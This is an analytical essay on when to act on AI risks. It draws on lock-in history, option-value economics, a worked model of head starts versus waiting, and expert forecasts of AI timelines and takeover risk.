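Adding balls late in the process can still change the odds, but it takes fifty times as many. These figures are only averages. With one ball of each colour at the start, red may end up with almost any share, so an early push improves the odds but doesn't guarantee the outcome. The urn also usually settles on a mixture; one colour takes over completely only when the feedback is stronger, as in Arthur's model. In real life, a government or a very large company can sometimes add the equivalent of fifty balls at once.

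### How often lock-in does harm

Early events can have lasting effects without doing much damage. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose objections Puffert describes, argue that harmful lock-in is rare because people can often see it coming and make money by preventing it. For example, if everyone would be better off with a rival technology once enough people used it, its owner can sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. A bad outcome may still last if nobody could have foreseen it, or if fixing it would cost more than it is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis don't call those cases market failures, a term they reserve for bad outcomes that people could have fixed at a net gain but didn't. They say nobody has demonstrated one.

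Liebowitz and Margolis seriously weakened the keyboard story. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments were dubious, and they cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. On any of these figures, the world has not lost much by keeping QWERTY. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) even found that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their day.

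British coal wagons are a better example of harm. The railways kept using small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although one historian estimates that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, so none had much reason to start replacing them. The wagons disappeared soon after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry. Puffert thinks this may be the market failure that Liebowitz and Margolis say nobody has found, though whether it qualifies depends on whether changing the ownership rules earlier would have been worth the cost.

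Their test is whether switching now would be worth the expense, but someone deciding whether to act early needs to know what a different choice would cost before anyone has to switch. George Stephenson took the width of his railway track from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it. Many engineers consider it too narrow but don't think conversion is worth the expense. A wider track would have cost relatively little in the 1820s. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard nothing has gone wrong, yet early action could have changed the outcome if anyone had known that a wider track would be better.

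Their remedy also works only if someone owns the better option and can profit from it. Nobody owns the practice of having a person review what an AI agent has written, so nobody can offer it at a discount until it catches on.

### Recombinant DNA and leaded petrol

Biologists acted early on recombinant DNA. By 1973 they could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some feared that a common gut bacterium might come to carry genes from a tumour virus. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded in 1976. The feared accidents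 didn't happen, and within a few years the institutes had relaxed the rules to exempt most experiments.

These scientists stopped before they knew whether the danger was real, something Collingridge thought very hard to justify. Stopping was easier because few laboratories could do the work, public money paid for most of it, and no industry yet depended on it. The episode is weak evidence that early control prevents disasters, because there may have been no disaster to prevent. It is better evidence that a field can take precautions early and drop them with little difficulty when they prove unnecessary. Berg himself doubted in 2008 that the approach would work as well in fields where many scientists work for private companies, as most of those who build advanced AI do.

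Leaded petrol is the opposite case. Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924, five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales in 1925 while the US Surgeon General held a conference. In 1926, a committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for further publicly funded research. The government never funded it, and for the next four decades industry paid for most of the research on the fuel's health effects.

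Carmakers designed engines that needed leaded gasoline. The United States began phasing out the lead only in the 1970s, partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. A complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 73 years after leaded gasoline was first sold. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

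The country eventually got rid of leaded petrol, but it could not undo the harm to children who had grown up breathing the fumes. A society can sometimes reverse a decision but not its effects, so being able to change course later is not always a reason to wait. Ignorance was only part of the problem. In 1925, when leaded petrol was just two years old, officials knew that lead was poisonous but still left most of the research to the companies that sold the fuel.

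### Whether competition has already fixed AI's course

Early choices matter only if people can make them, and many people think competition has already settled where AI is going. A company that holds back loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back falls behind its rival. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He sees only financial and physical constraints on them.

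Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to President Obama, rejects this fatalism in his September essay *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026). He observes that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market sets the pace, and both say they can't stop because of China. Rhodes calls this powerlessness "an illusion" and lists measures a government could impose, including standard safety tests before release, reports of worrying incidents and a ban on certain uses.

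The list shows that options exist, but not that anyone will take them. Rhodes thinks regulation depends on the US government, whose president had just told an industry audience that talk of a robot takeover is "a hoax". Each party's excuse may also be true. One AI company, for example, cannot slow down all the others. But Rhodes is right that this doesn't make companies and governments powerless when they act together.

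Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue more generally in *Power and Progress* (2023) that society can change the direction of technology as well as its speed. Engineers can use the same advance to replace workers, to watch them more closely or to make them better at their jobs. The choice depends largely on who makes it, what they think progress is and whether anyone else has the power to object. In the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, mills produced far more cloth while most workers' real wages barely rose. Pay improved later, as new industries needed more people and workers gained the right to organise and vote.

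Acemoglu and Johnson's more hopeful example is renewable energy. Public pressure led governments to subsidise solar and wind power, manufacturers learned by producing more, and costs fell steeply. This fits Arthur's advice, because increasing returns favoured a technology that governments had deliberately chosen. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, scholars of technology also mostly think that society shapes technology, while almost every influential American who talks about AI presents it as out of control.

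The United States and China have different goals in AI as well as different strategies, as Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* points out. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* says the US economy is increasingly a bet on deep learning, the method behind current AI, mostly because of decisions by private companies. Rhodes sees China concentrating on areas such as robotics and industrial efficiency. The idea of a race has also influenced policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* connects it to the controls on advanced chip exports that the United States imposed in October 2022. But even if people talked themselves into the race, neither side can easily withdraw from it.

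Competition tightly constrains some choices, above all how fast to develop the most capable models, because whoever slows down alone falls behind. It can also discourage openness. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may be reluctant to track or share how much of their research is done by AI unless their rivals do the same.

Diplomacy shows the same limits. In September, Gewirtz and Sheehan wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. In November, the US Treasury Secretary described a new dialogue with China about testing models and reporting serious incidents. It includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that the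 two presidents also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, though neither side has explained how this will work. Rivals can evidently agree on measures that make both safer without requiring much sacrifice from either, but they have not yet agreed to slow development.

Many other decisions have little to do with either race. China gains nothing when an American school decides how pupils may use AI in their homework, and a hospital can require a doctor to approve an AI diagnosis without slowing any AI company. Competition limits some ordinary businesses more than others. A profitable firm can afford to keep training junior staff, but one with thin margins may have to stop if a competitor does.

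### Which AI arrangements are hardening now

Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that a few private firms are writing the rules of a new system through which Americans will read, deliberate and decide. The comparison to a constitution is more accurate about who makes the rules than about how permanent they are. The framers deliberately made the US Constitution hard to amend, whereas AI companies change their models several times a year. Some arrangements around the models will probably last longer, and the mechanisms that David and Arthur describe suggest which ones.

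Default settings in workplace tools are the closest parallel to the keyboard. Someone at a software company decides whether an agent can send an email without approval, or whether it keeps a readable record of its work. Staff get used to the setting, managers plan deadlines around it and other programs come to rely on it. The company could change the setting in an afternoon, but its customers would need longer to adapt, so it will probably leave the setting alone. StrongDM's rule against humans reviewing code is easy to reverse in the first month, but after two years someone would have to make sense of a large product whose code no person has read.

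Dependence on a few suppliers is becoming entrenched faster in some parts of the AI industry than in others. Replacing one language model with another is fairly easy, since many companies now offer good ones. Moving the permissions, tests and stored records that a firm has built up around one supplier's agents is harder. Lock-in is probably strongest in chips. Programmers have been writing software for Nvidia's CUDA system since 2007, and because CUDA is designed for Nvidia's own chips, each new program makes those chips more attractive. AI could weaken this lock-in, because a good coding agent can rewrite programs for a competitor's chips, which makes switching cheaper.

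Courts deliberately let early decisions shape later ones. Judges look to earlier rulings, and companies invest based on them. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but had no right to build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so the legality of training on books is less settled than the headlines suggested. A Supreme Court decision would be much harder to change.

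Open release is the most permanent of these choices. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can never get all the copies back. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted the weights online within about a week, and they have circulated ever since. This permanence matters little for a weak model that better ones will soon replace, but a great deal for one that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Open models also make firms less dependent on a few suppliers, because a firm can run its own copy, which no company can take away. A government that restricts open release to control dangerous models may therefore increase reliance on a handful of companies.

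## When is it better to act now than to wait and learn?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private this year can still publish them next year, but it cannot take them back once they are published. If researchers are likely to find out within the year whether the model is dangerous, waiting has an advantage that a simple comparison of benefits and risks leaves out. Economists call this advantage option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more.

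### Which mistake is easier to undo

The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower the net benefit of the activity that causes it, so an efficient policy restricts the activity. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the reasoning using the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming.

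Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landowner can clear a forest for farmland worth 60 this decade and 60 the next. Left standing, the forest is worth 20 this decade. Next decade it has an equal chance of being worth 150, if its plants prove valuable, or 10, if they don't. Clearing it now brings 120 and keeping it for good brings 100 on average, so clearing is better if those are the only choices. But the owner can also wait ten years, learn whether the plants are valuable, and then choose. That brings 20, plus either 150 from keeping the forest or 60 from clearing it, for an average of 125. The option value is 5, the difference between waiting and the better of the two immediate commitments.

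Waiting is better here only because the owner learns something that could change the decision. If ten years of study would reveal nothing, waiting would bring at most 100, and the owner should clear the forest at once. Option value can also be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, uncertainty justified protecting more forest, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world.

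Sometimes waiting does irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give the example of a lake that receives sewage. Algae spread, the trout die, and a less desirable fish may take their place, which keeps the trout from returning even when the water is clean again. The city may therefore lose the trout for good if it waits, whereas if it treats the sewage now, it can stop later if the treatment proves unnecessary.

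Fisher and Hanemann's idea of a critical period gives a more exact meaning to the end of a window for action. A period is critical if, once it has passed without action, acting would never again be worthwhile, whatever people learned afterwards. In a critical period, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for action, because new knowledge is useless to someone who can no longer act on it. Before the critical period, the prospect of learning could either strengthen or weaken that case.

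Early action can also be irreversible, since a city cannot get back the money it spends on a treatment plant. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) modeled both lasting damage and unrecoverable costs, and found that more uncertainty always meant more delay. In one example, society should cut emissions once 6.7 million tons of a pollutant have built up. If the random changes in that amount are four times as large, it should wait until there are 16.2 million tons. Adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while waiting another month adds only a month of pollution. But Pindyck assumed that none of the cost could be recovered, and admitted that this may be extreme.

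Political commitments are hard to reverse too. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims counts political inflexibility as a reason for caution about early policy, and says economic irreversibility often outweighs the environmental kind.

Uncertainty about AI therefore favours whichever course is easier to reverse, and whether that means acting or waiting depends on the measure. A government can hire a small team of testers on two-year contracts and not renew them. A licensing law is harder to repeal once companies have paid to comply with it and the largest have noticed that it keeps competitors out. So the same doubts about how dangerous AI will be are a reason to hire the testers now and to take longer over the law.

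### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. Society learns about the danger by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

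In their main example, the chance that a disaster is coming at all starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After t years without one, the chance that it is still to come is:

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

This falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The annual damage is between one and five times what a sector produces, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot go back. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, society should take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere, or almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

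It seems odd to adopt a better technology more slowly, and there are two reasons for it. A technology that improves faster would also do more damage in a disaster. And when its benefits grow quickly, most of their value lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of it. The example sets the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it lies in the future, at 4%. A loss of 1 a year that grows at rate g then adds up, in today's terms, to:

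1 / (0.04 − g)

At 2.6% growth this is 71, and at 3.8% it is 500. Much of the result therefore comes from choosing a growth rate just below the discount rate. The formula for the best adoption path also shows that the faster technology falls behind only after more than twenty years:

| Years since the start | Sectors that should have adopted it, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
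| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

In the example, hardly any sector should adopt the new technology in the first ten years at either growth rate, partly because the technology is assumed to start out no better than the old one. The table is not a timetable for AI. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there, the paradox disappears and faster growth calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on the assumptions and that the true values are hugely uncertain.

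Another result depends less on the numbers. A firm that adopts AI gets the extra output but bears only part of the damage, so firms adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order across sectors. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for a democracy. A tax on all AI use would slow adoption but couldn't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a rule that keeps AI out of the sectors where it could do most harm until a set date and lets other sectors adopt it freely. They show that some version of this rule always improves on no regulation.

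### Whether people have to use AI to learn about its harms

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions the assumption that society learns about AI just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) compares this "lab learning" with learning by doing, in which a harm is discovered only if people use the technology. In his two-period model, the chance of noticing a real harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted AI by then.

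For example, suppose a year of full use of AI brings a benefit of 1, but there is a 35% chance that AI is harmful, in which case a year of full use also does damage of 3. The expected damage is 1.05, so the first year of use loses 0.05 on average. But if everyone adopts AI, they find out whether it is harmful and can stop after a year if it is. There is a 65% chance that it is safe and brings another 1 in the second year, so the expected total over two years is 0.60. The table gives the totals for other choices, without discounting.

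| First year | Expected total if people can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| No one uses it, and no one learns anything | 0 | 0 |
| Half of possible users adopt it | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Everyone adopts it | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| No one uses it, but laboratory tests settle the question | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If people can learn about AI only by using it, and can stop later, they should all adopt it straight away, even though they expect a loss in the first year. If they cannot stop, a limited start is best. But if tests can settle the question before adoption, waiting is better than either. Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversible adoption calls for caution. They disagree mainly about where the information comes from, though Acemoglu and Lensman accept that learning from early use might justify experiments in a few sectors. Fisher and Hanemann raised the same issue in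 a 1986 footnote, which said that the case for controlling pollution is weaker if leaving it uncontrolled teaches people something useful about its effects.

Each assumption fits some harms better than others. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps someone design a pathogen, and they should find out that way rather than from use. Tests before release also work fairly well for medicines and buildings, but they work badly when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. Gans mentions a social media algorithm that looks innocuous at first but affects behaviour more broadly once it is widely used. No laboratory test could have shown what happens to a profession when firms stop training juniors, or how pupils study after five years with a chatbot. We would learn very little about harms like these from a long delay before any use.

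Even so, learning from use rarely requires everyone to adopt AI at once. In Gans's model, a trial in 1% of schools has only a 1% chance of revealing a real harm. A well-designed trial that randomly assigned AI tutors to 50 of 5,000 schools could do far better, at least for effects that appear within a year or two. When a small trial can reveal nearly as much as full adoption, it keeps most of the option value and does little damage if the AI proves harmful. Rapid adoption is more useful for learning about harms that appear only at scale, such as the effect on wages when most firms in an industry use AI.

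Preparing to limit the damage from AI helps no matter how people learn about that damage. Gans describes spending on social security, cyber-security and trusted sources of information as a form of insurance. If such measures reduced the damage in the example from 3 to 2.5, the result of full, irreversible adoption would rise from −0.10 to 0.25. People would also need to learn less before adopting AI, because a mistake would do less harm.

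### What it costs to act too early

A common argument for preparing early is that being late is much worse than being early. Sarma and colleagues describe this "asymmetry of costs". If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, people may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and governments may improvise rules in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have spent early on technical staff, tests and monitoring that are useful anyway. For dangerous capabilities, Sarma and colleagues accept the argument and advise governments to plan for the shorter plausible timelines.

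The arguments they give against acting early apply more to rules than to staff and tests. A large company can hire fifty people to deal with a new regulation, while a start-up may have to give up, so an early rule can protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Restrictions on open models can concentrate power in a few developers. Broad restrictions on what AI may do can also prevent defensive uses, such as finding security flaws before criminals do.

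Early rules may also prevent useful work, and Sarma and colleagues point out that no one can count innovations that people never pursued. Researchers can sometimes estimate the loss indirectly. In a study that Gans cites, patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after suppliers faced only the possibility of extended legal liability. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful invention, but the drop is large.

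Winter and Bullock use nuclear power as a warning in *Radical Optionality*. They think overregulation made it too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power would have prevented. That estimate depends on how many more reactors countries would have built under lighter rules, which is hard to know. But the example is a useful reminder that delaying a life-saving technology can lead to deaths.

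The asymmetry argument also sets no clear limit on spending. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, is an expected loss of $100 million. Anyone who can imagine ten such risks can use them to justify spending a billion dollars. But a measure is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, so anyone who proposes one should also say how much less likely or less harmful it would make the disaster.

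Waiting does not always lead to better rules either. The Institute for Progress, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, argues for some preparation now partly because disruption could produce a political backlash and badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Policymakers often have to choose between writing a rule before they understand the problem and writing one hastily after it has frightened them.

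To avoid both, Winter and Bullock propose that governments hold back from heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well, because that takes years and is useful in many different futures. Governments would spend a little now to keep the option of acting later. Winter and Bullock say their measures would put only a negligible burden on AI companies. That is probably true of hiring government experts and protecting whistleblowers, but less obviously true of mandatory testing before release, which they also propose. Their proposal is most persuasive for measures that take a long time to build and are easy to abandon.

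### How to compare a head start with a year of learning

A simple calculation shows when a slow measure is worth starting before anyone is sure that it will be necessary. Suppose a government is considering an agency that can test AI models and block dangerous ones. The agency takes L years to build, and each year there is a chance p that a model appears which it should block, if none has appeared before. If work starts now, the chance of being caught unready is:

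1 − (1 − p)^L

If work starts next year, the government is exposed for one more year, so L becomes L + 1. The difference between the two is what an immediate start gains:

p(1 − p)^L

This is the chance that the first dangerous model appears in the one year when an agency that started now would be ready and an agency that started next year would not.

| Yearly chance that the need arises | Chance of being caught unready by starting now (3 years to build) | Reduction from starting now instead of next year (3 years to build) | The same reduction for a measure that takes 1 year |
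|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 27.1% | 7.3 points | 9.0 points |
| 25% | 57.8% | 10.5 points | 18.8 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 6.3 points | 25.0 points |

For the three-year agency, the gain from starting now is largest when the yearly chance of the need arising is 25%, which means it arises after four years on average. At 2%, the government will probably be ready whichever year it starts, and at 50% it will probably be too late either way. For a measure that takes L years to build, the gain is largest when the yearly chance, p, is 1/(L + 1), so measures that take longer to build gain most from a prompt start at lower yearly chances. Very fast change favours quick measures. At 50% a year, starting a one-year measure now cuts the chance of being caught unready by 25 percentage points, four times as much as starting the three-year agency now.

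Someone who expects the fastest scenario should therefore put less effort into founding institutions and more into work that people can finish within months. Sarma and colleagues say that many of their proposed preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest timelines, and conclude that governments should begin immediately and put quick measures first. The calculation supports prioritizing quick measures more strongly than it supports beginning everything immediately.

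However, this lesson applies only to harms that a late measure cannot reduce, such as the release of a dangerous model's weights. If the harm continues until the measure is ready, starting a year earlier prevents a year of harm whenever the need arises within L + 1 years, even if it arises before the measure is complete. For a three-year measure, the chance of this is 34% when p is 10% and 94% when p is 50%, so it keeps rising as change gets faster. For example, if many people lose their jobs next year, better unemployment insurance that starts paying in three years is late, but still much better than insurance that starts paying in four.

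A fair comparison also has to count what people would learn by waiting. Let H be the harm that the agency would prevent if it were ready in time, and W the value of waiting a year. W includes the money the government saves by starting later and the mistakes that better information would help it avoid. Starting now is better if:

p(1 − p)^L × H > W

Suppose an agency would take three years to build and would prevent $5 billion of harm. Waiting a year to start would save $50 million in running costs. The extra year of study would also have a 20% chance of revealing that the design is wrong, which would save $200 million, or $40 million on average. Waiting is therefore worth $90 million. If the harm has a 10% chance of occurring each year, starting now is worth about $365 million and is clearly better. If the yearly chance is 2%, starting now is worth about $94 million, and the decision could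 go either way.

Now suppose that the government is considering a licensing law instead. The danger, lead time and benefit are the same, but the law is much harder to undo, and a badly designed one would cost companies and their customers $3 billion before Congress could repeal it. The same 20% chance of discovering the mistake makes waiting worth at least $600 million. Starting now is never worth more than about $527 million, whatever the yearly chance, so the government should wait.

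Often a government can start part of a measure and postpone the rest. For example, it could spend a year recruiting testers and drafting a law without passing it. This shortens the lead time and commits little money, so the government gets most of the benefit of both starting and waiting. It can also agree in advance on an event that would trigger the next stage. The danger is that the government will count the draft as preparation and never finish the work.

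The calculation assumes that a half-built agency is useless, that an emergency wouldn't speed up the work, and that starting work on the agency doesn't affect what AI developers do. It also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, when for AI it is probably rising. If it is rising, the gain from starting now on an agency that takes three years to build still depends on the chance that the need first arises in the fourth year. More danger in the fourth year raises that gain, and more danger in the first three years lowers it. Above all, nobody knows p. With every other assumption unchanged, a head start is worth $94 million if p is 2% and $527 million if p is 25%.

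## How much weight should the fastest scenarios get?

A head start is worth far more if the danger is near than if it is distant, and experts disagree about which it is. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues that planners should give some probability to every date that well-informed people find credible. He thinks they should plan for that whole range instead of trying to decide who is right.

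Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

Ord thinks everyone's forecast should have roughly this shape, partly because a confident forecaster has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong. The forecasters are also less sure than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His forecast implied a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. On that forecast, someone who planned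 only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of planning for the wrong one.

A minister who hears that experts disagree may choose the date that suits the government. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting within a year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't agree until AI is already transforming the world and only crude emergency measures are left. In a July interview, Ord said the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts this year, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts in ten years.

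### The fast end of expert opinion

The shortest forecasts have become much shorter since March. In November Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. He began by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, which he called his most important sentence. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his explanation that AI systems would be in charge, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

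In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said he thinks the risk of takeover over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, at about one in three over the same period without a slowdown. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to Gibbs (2026) in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

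These numbers are one expert's judgment, and nobody else can check how he reached them. They also leave an even chance that no takeover will have happened by late 2029. If the risk were the same in each of the three years, it would be about 21% a year, which is close to the rate at which a three-year measure gains most from starting immediately. So even someone who accepts Christiano's estimate has no reason to give up on everything that takes three years.

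The *AI 2027* team has moved in the same direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%.

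A surprise like that is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it is also a reason to doubt the model that missed it. Only last December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model did. Other forecasters' timelines have swung back and forth too. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how they shortened in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and lengthened again later that year. He recorded it in January, and by the time he published it, timelines were already shortening again.

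The record of past forecasts somewhat favours the fast end. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record in geopolitics, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. This weakens Ord's argument from disagreement, because blending everyone's forecasts gives weight to groups that have done badly on this subject. But 18 months of faster progress than expected is only weak evidence about whether AI will take over by 2029.

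Ord's median of 2038 predates the November evidence and may now be too late. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, updated strongly towards earlier dates in response to METR's report (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). A forecast can move earlier and still cover a wide range of dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer.

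### Whether work on short timelines achieves more

In the field, a "timeline" is the time left until AI reaches some milestone. Someone who thinks a short timeline is unlikely may still have good reasons to concentrate on it. Society would be least prepared, so there would be more risk to remove. Fewer people would be working on the problem, because governments and charities would not have had ten years to notice and fund it. The work is also more concrete, because researchers can study the models that will matter and advisers know which officials and companies will make the decisions. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may be in the lead, China may have a strong chip industry of its own, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters want.

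Work aimed at short timelines also tends to remain useful if advanced AI arrives late. Researchers who spent 2027 on emergency safety methods can turn to other problems in 2030, but a ten-year programme that is two years old when AI arrives may have produced nothing.

However, people may not be able to reduce a risk much even if it is high. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If nothing people could finish by then would help, work aimed at that scenario would achieve little.

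Ord accepts part of the case for short timelines and wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for the early arrival of advanced AI than its probability alone would justify. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone further and are betting on early arrival, though he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

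Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, tries to put numbers on the question in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026. Leverage here means how much good an effort would do if a given timeline turned out to be true, leaving aside how likely that timeline is. The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

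For work that prevents an AI takeover, the good done is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictator would probably end up in charge anyway. The note treats the value of the future as the chance that it turns out close to the best possible, and finds that chance by multiplying four probabilities:

1. Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost all of the world's resources.
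2. No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, does lasting damage.
3. Enough of the people who hold power have good values.
4. They think those values through well and can strike bargains with people who hold different ones.

For 2027, the first author's figures are 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or 0.21. The results for all three dates are:

| | Full automation by end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
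|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Second author | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The second author is much more pessimistic, mainly because they estimate a 16% chance of good values in 2027, compared with the first author's 57%. But both find that preventing a takeover is worth most in 2035. The first author's estimates make it worth 29% more than in 2027 and 93% more than in 2045, while the second author's make it worth 54% and 58% more. (The first author's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which would lower the 93% to 75%.) Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

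The 2027 figure is lower mainly because very rapid progress could let a few people seize power. The 2045 figure is lower mainly because both authors think China is more likely to lead by then, and that a Chinese lead would make extreme concentration of power more likely. A reader who rejects those political judgments has little reason to accept the ranking.

The note doesn't estimate how much people could reduce risk on each timeline, though that may matter more than anything in the table. It does argue that skilled people who can start at once probably have the most leverage on shorter timelines, because new recruits would arrive too late. It suggests that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, since tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should tentatively aim for even later dates,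 because their work only matters if there is no AI takeover, and the note considers a takeover less likely on longer timelines.

The estimates are fragile, as the note acknowledges. Its authors initially expected the long timeline to have the most valuable future, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first. The method is still useful because it requires people who favour short timelines to say how much more risk they could remove in them. Davidson's November update doesn't change the leverage figures, which leave out probability, but it makes the 2027 figures more relevant.

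### A quick project and a slow one

Many useful things take years to produce results, such as a new research field, an organisation or a career in government. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about catastrophic risks. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and in March he estimated a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive first. But that chance reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth.

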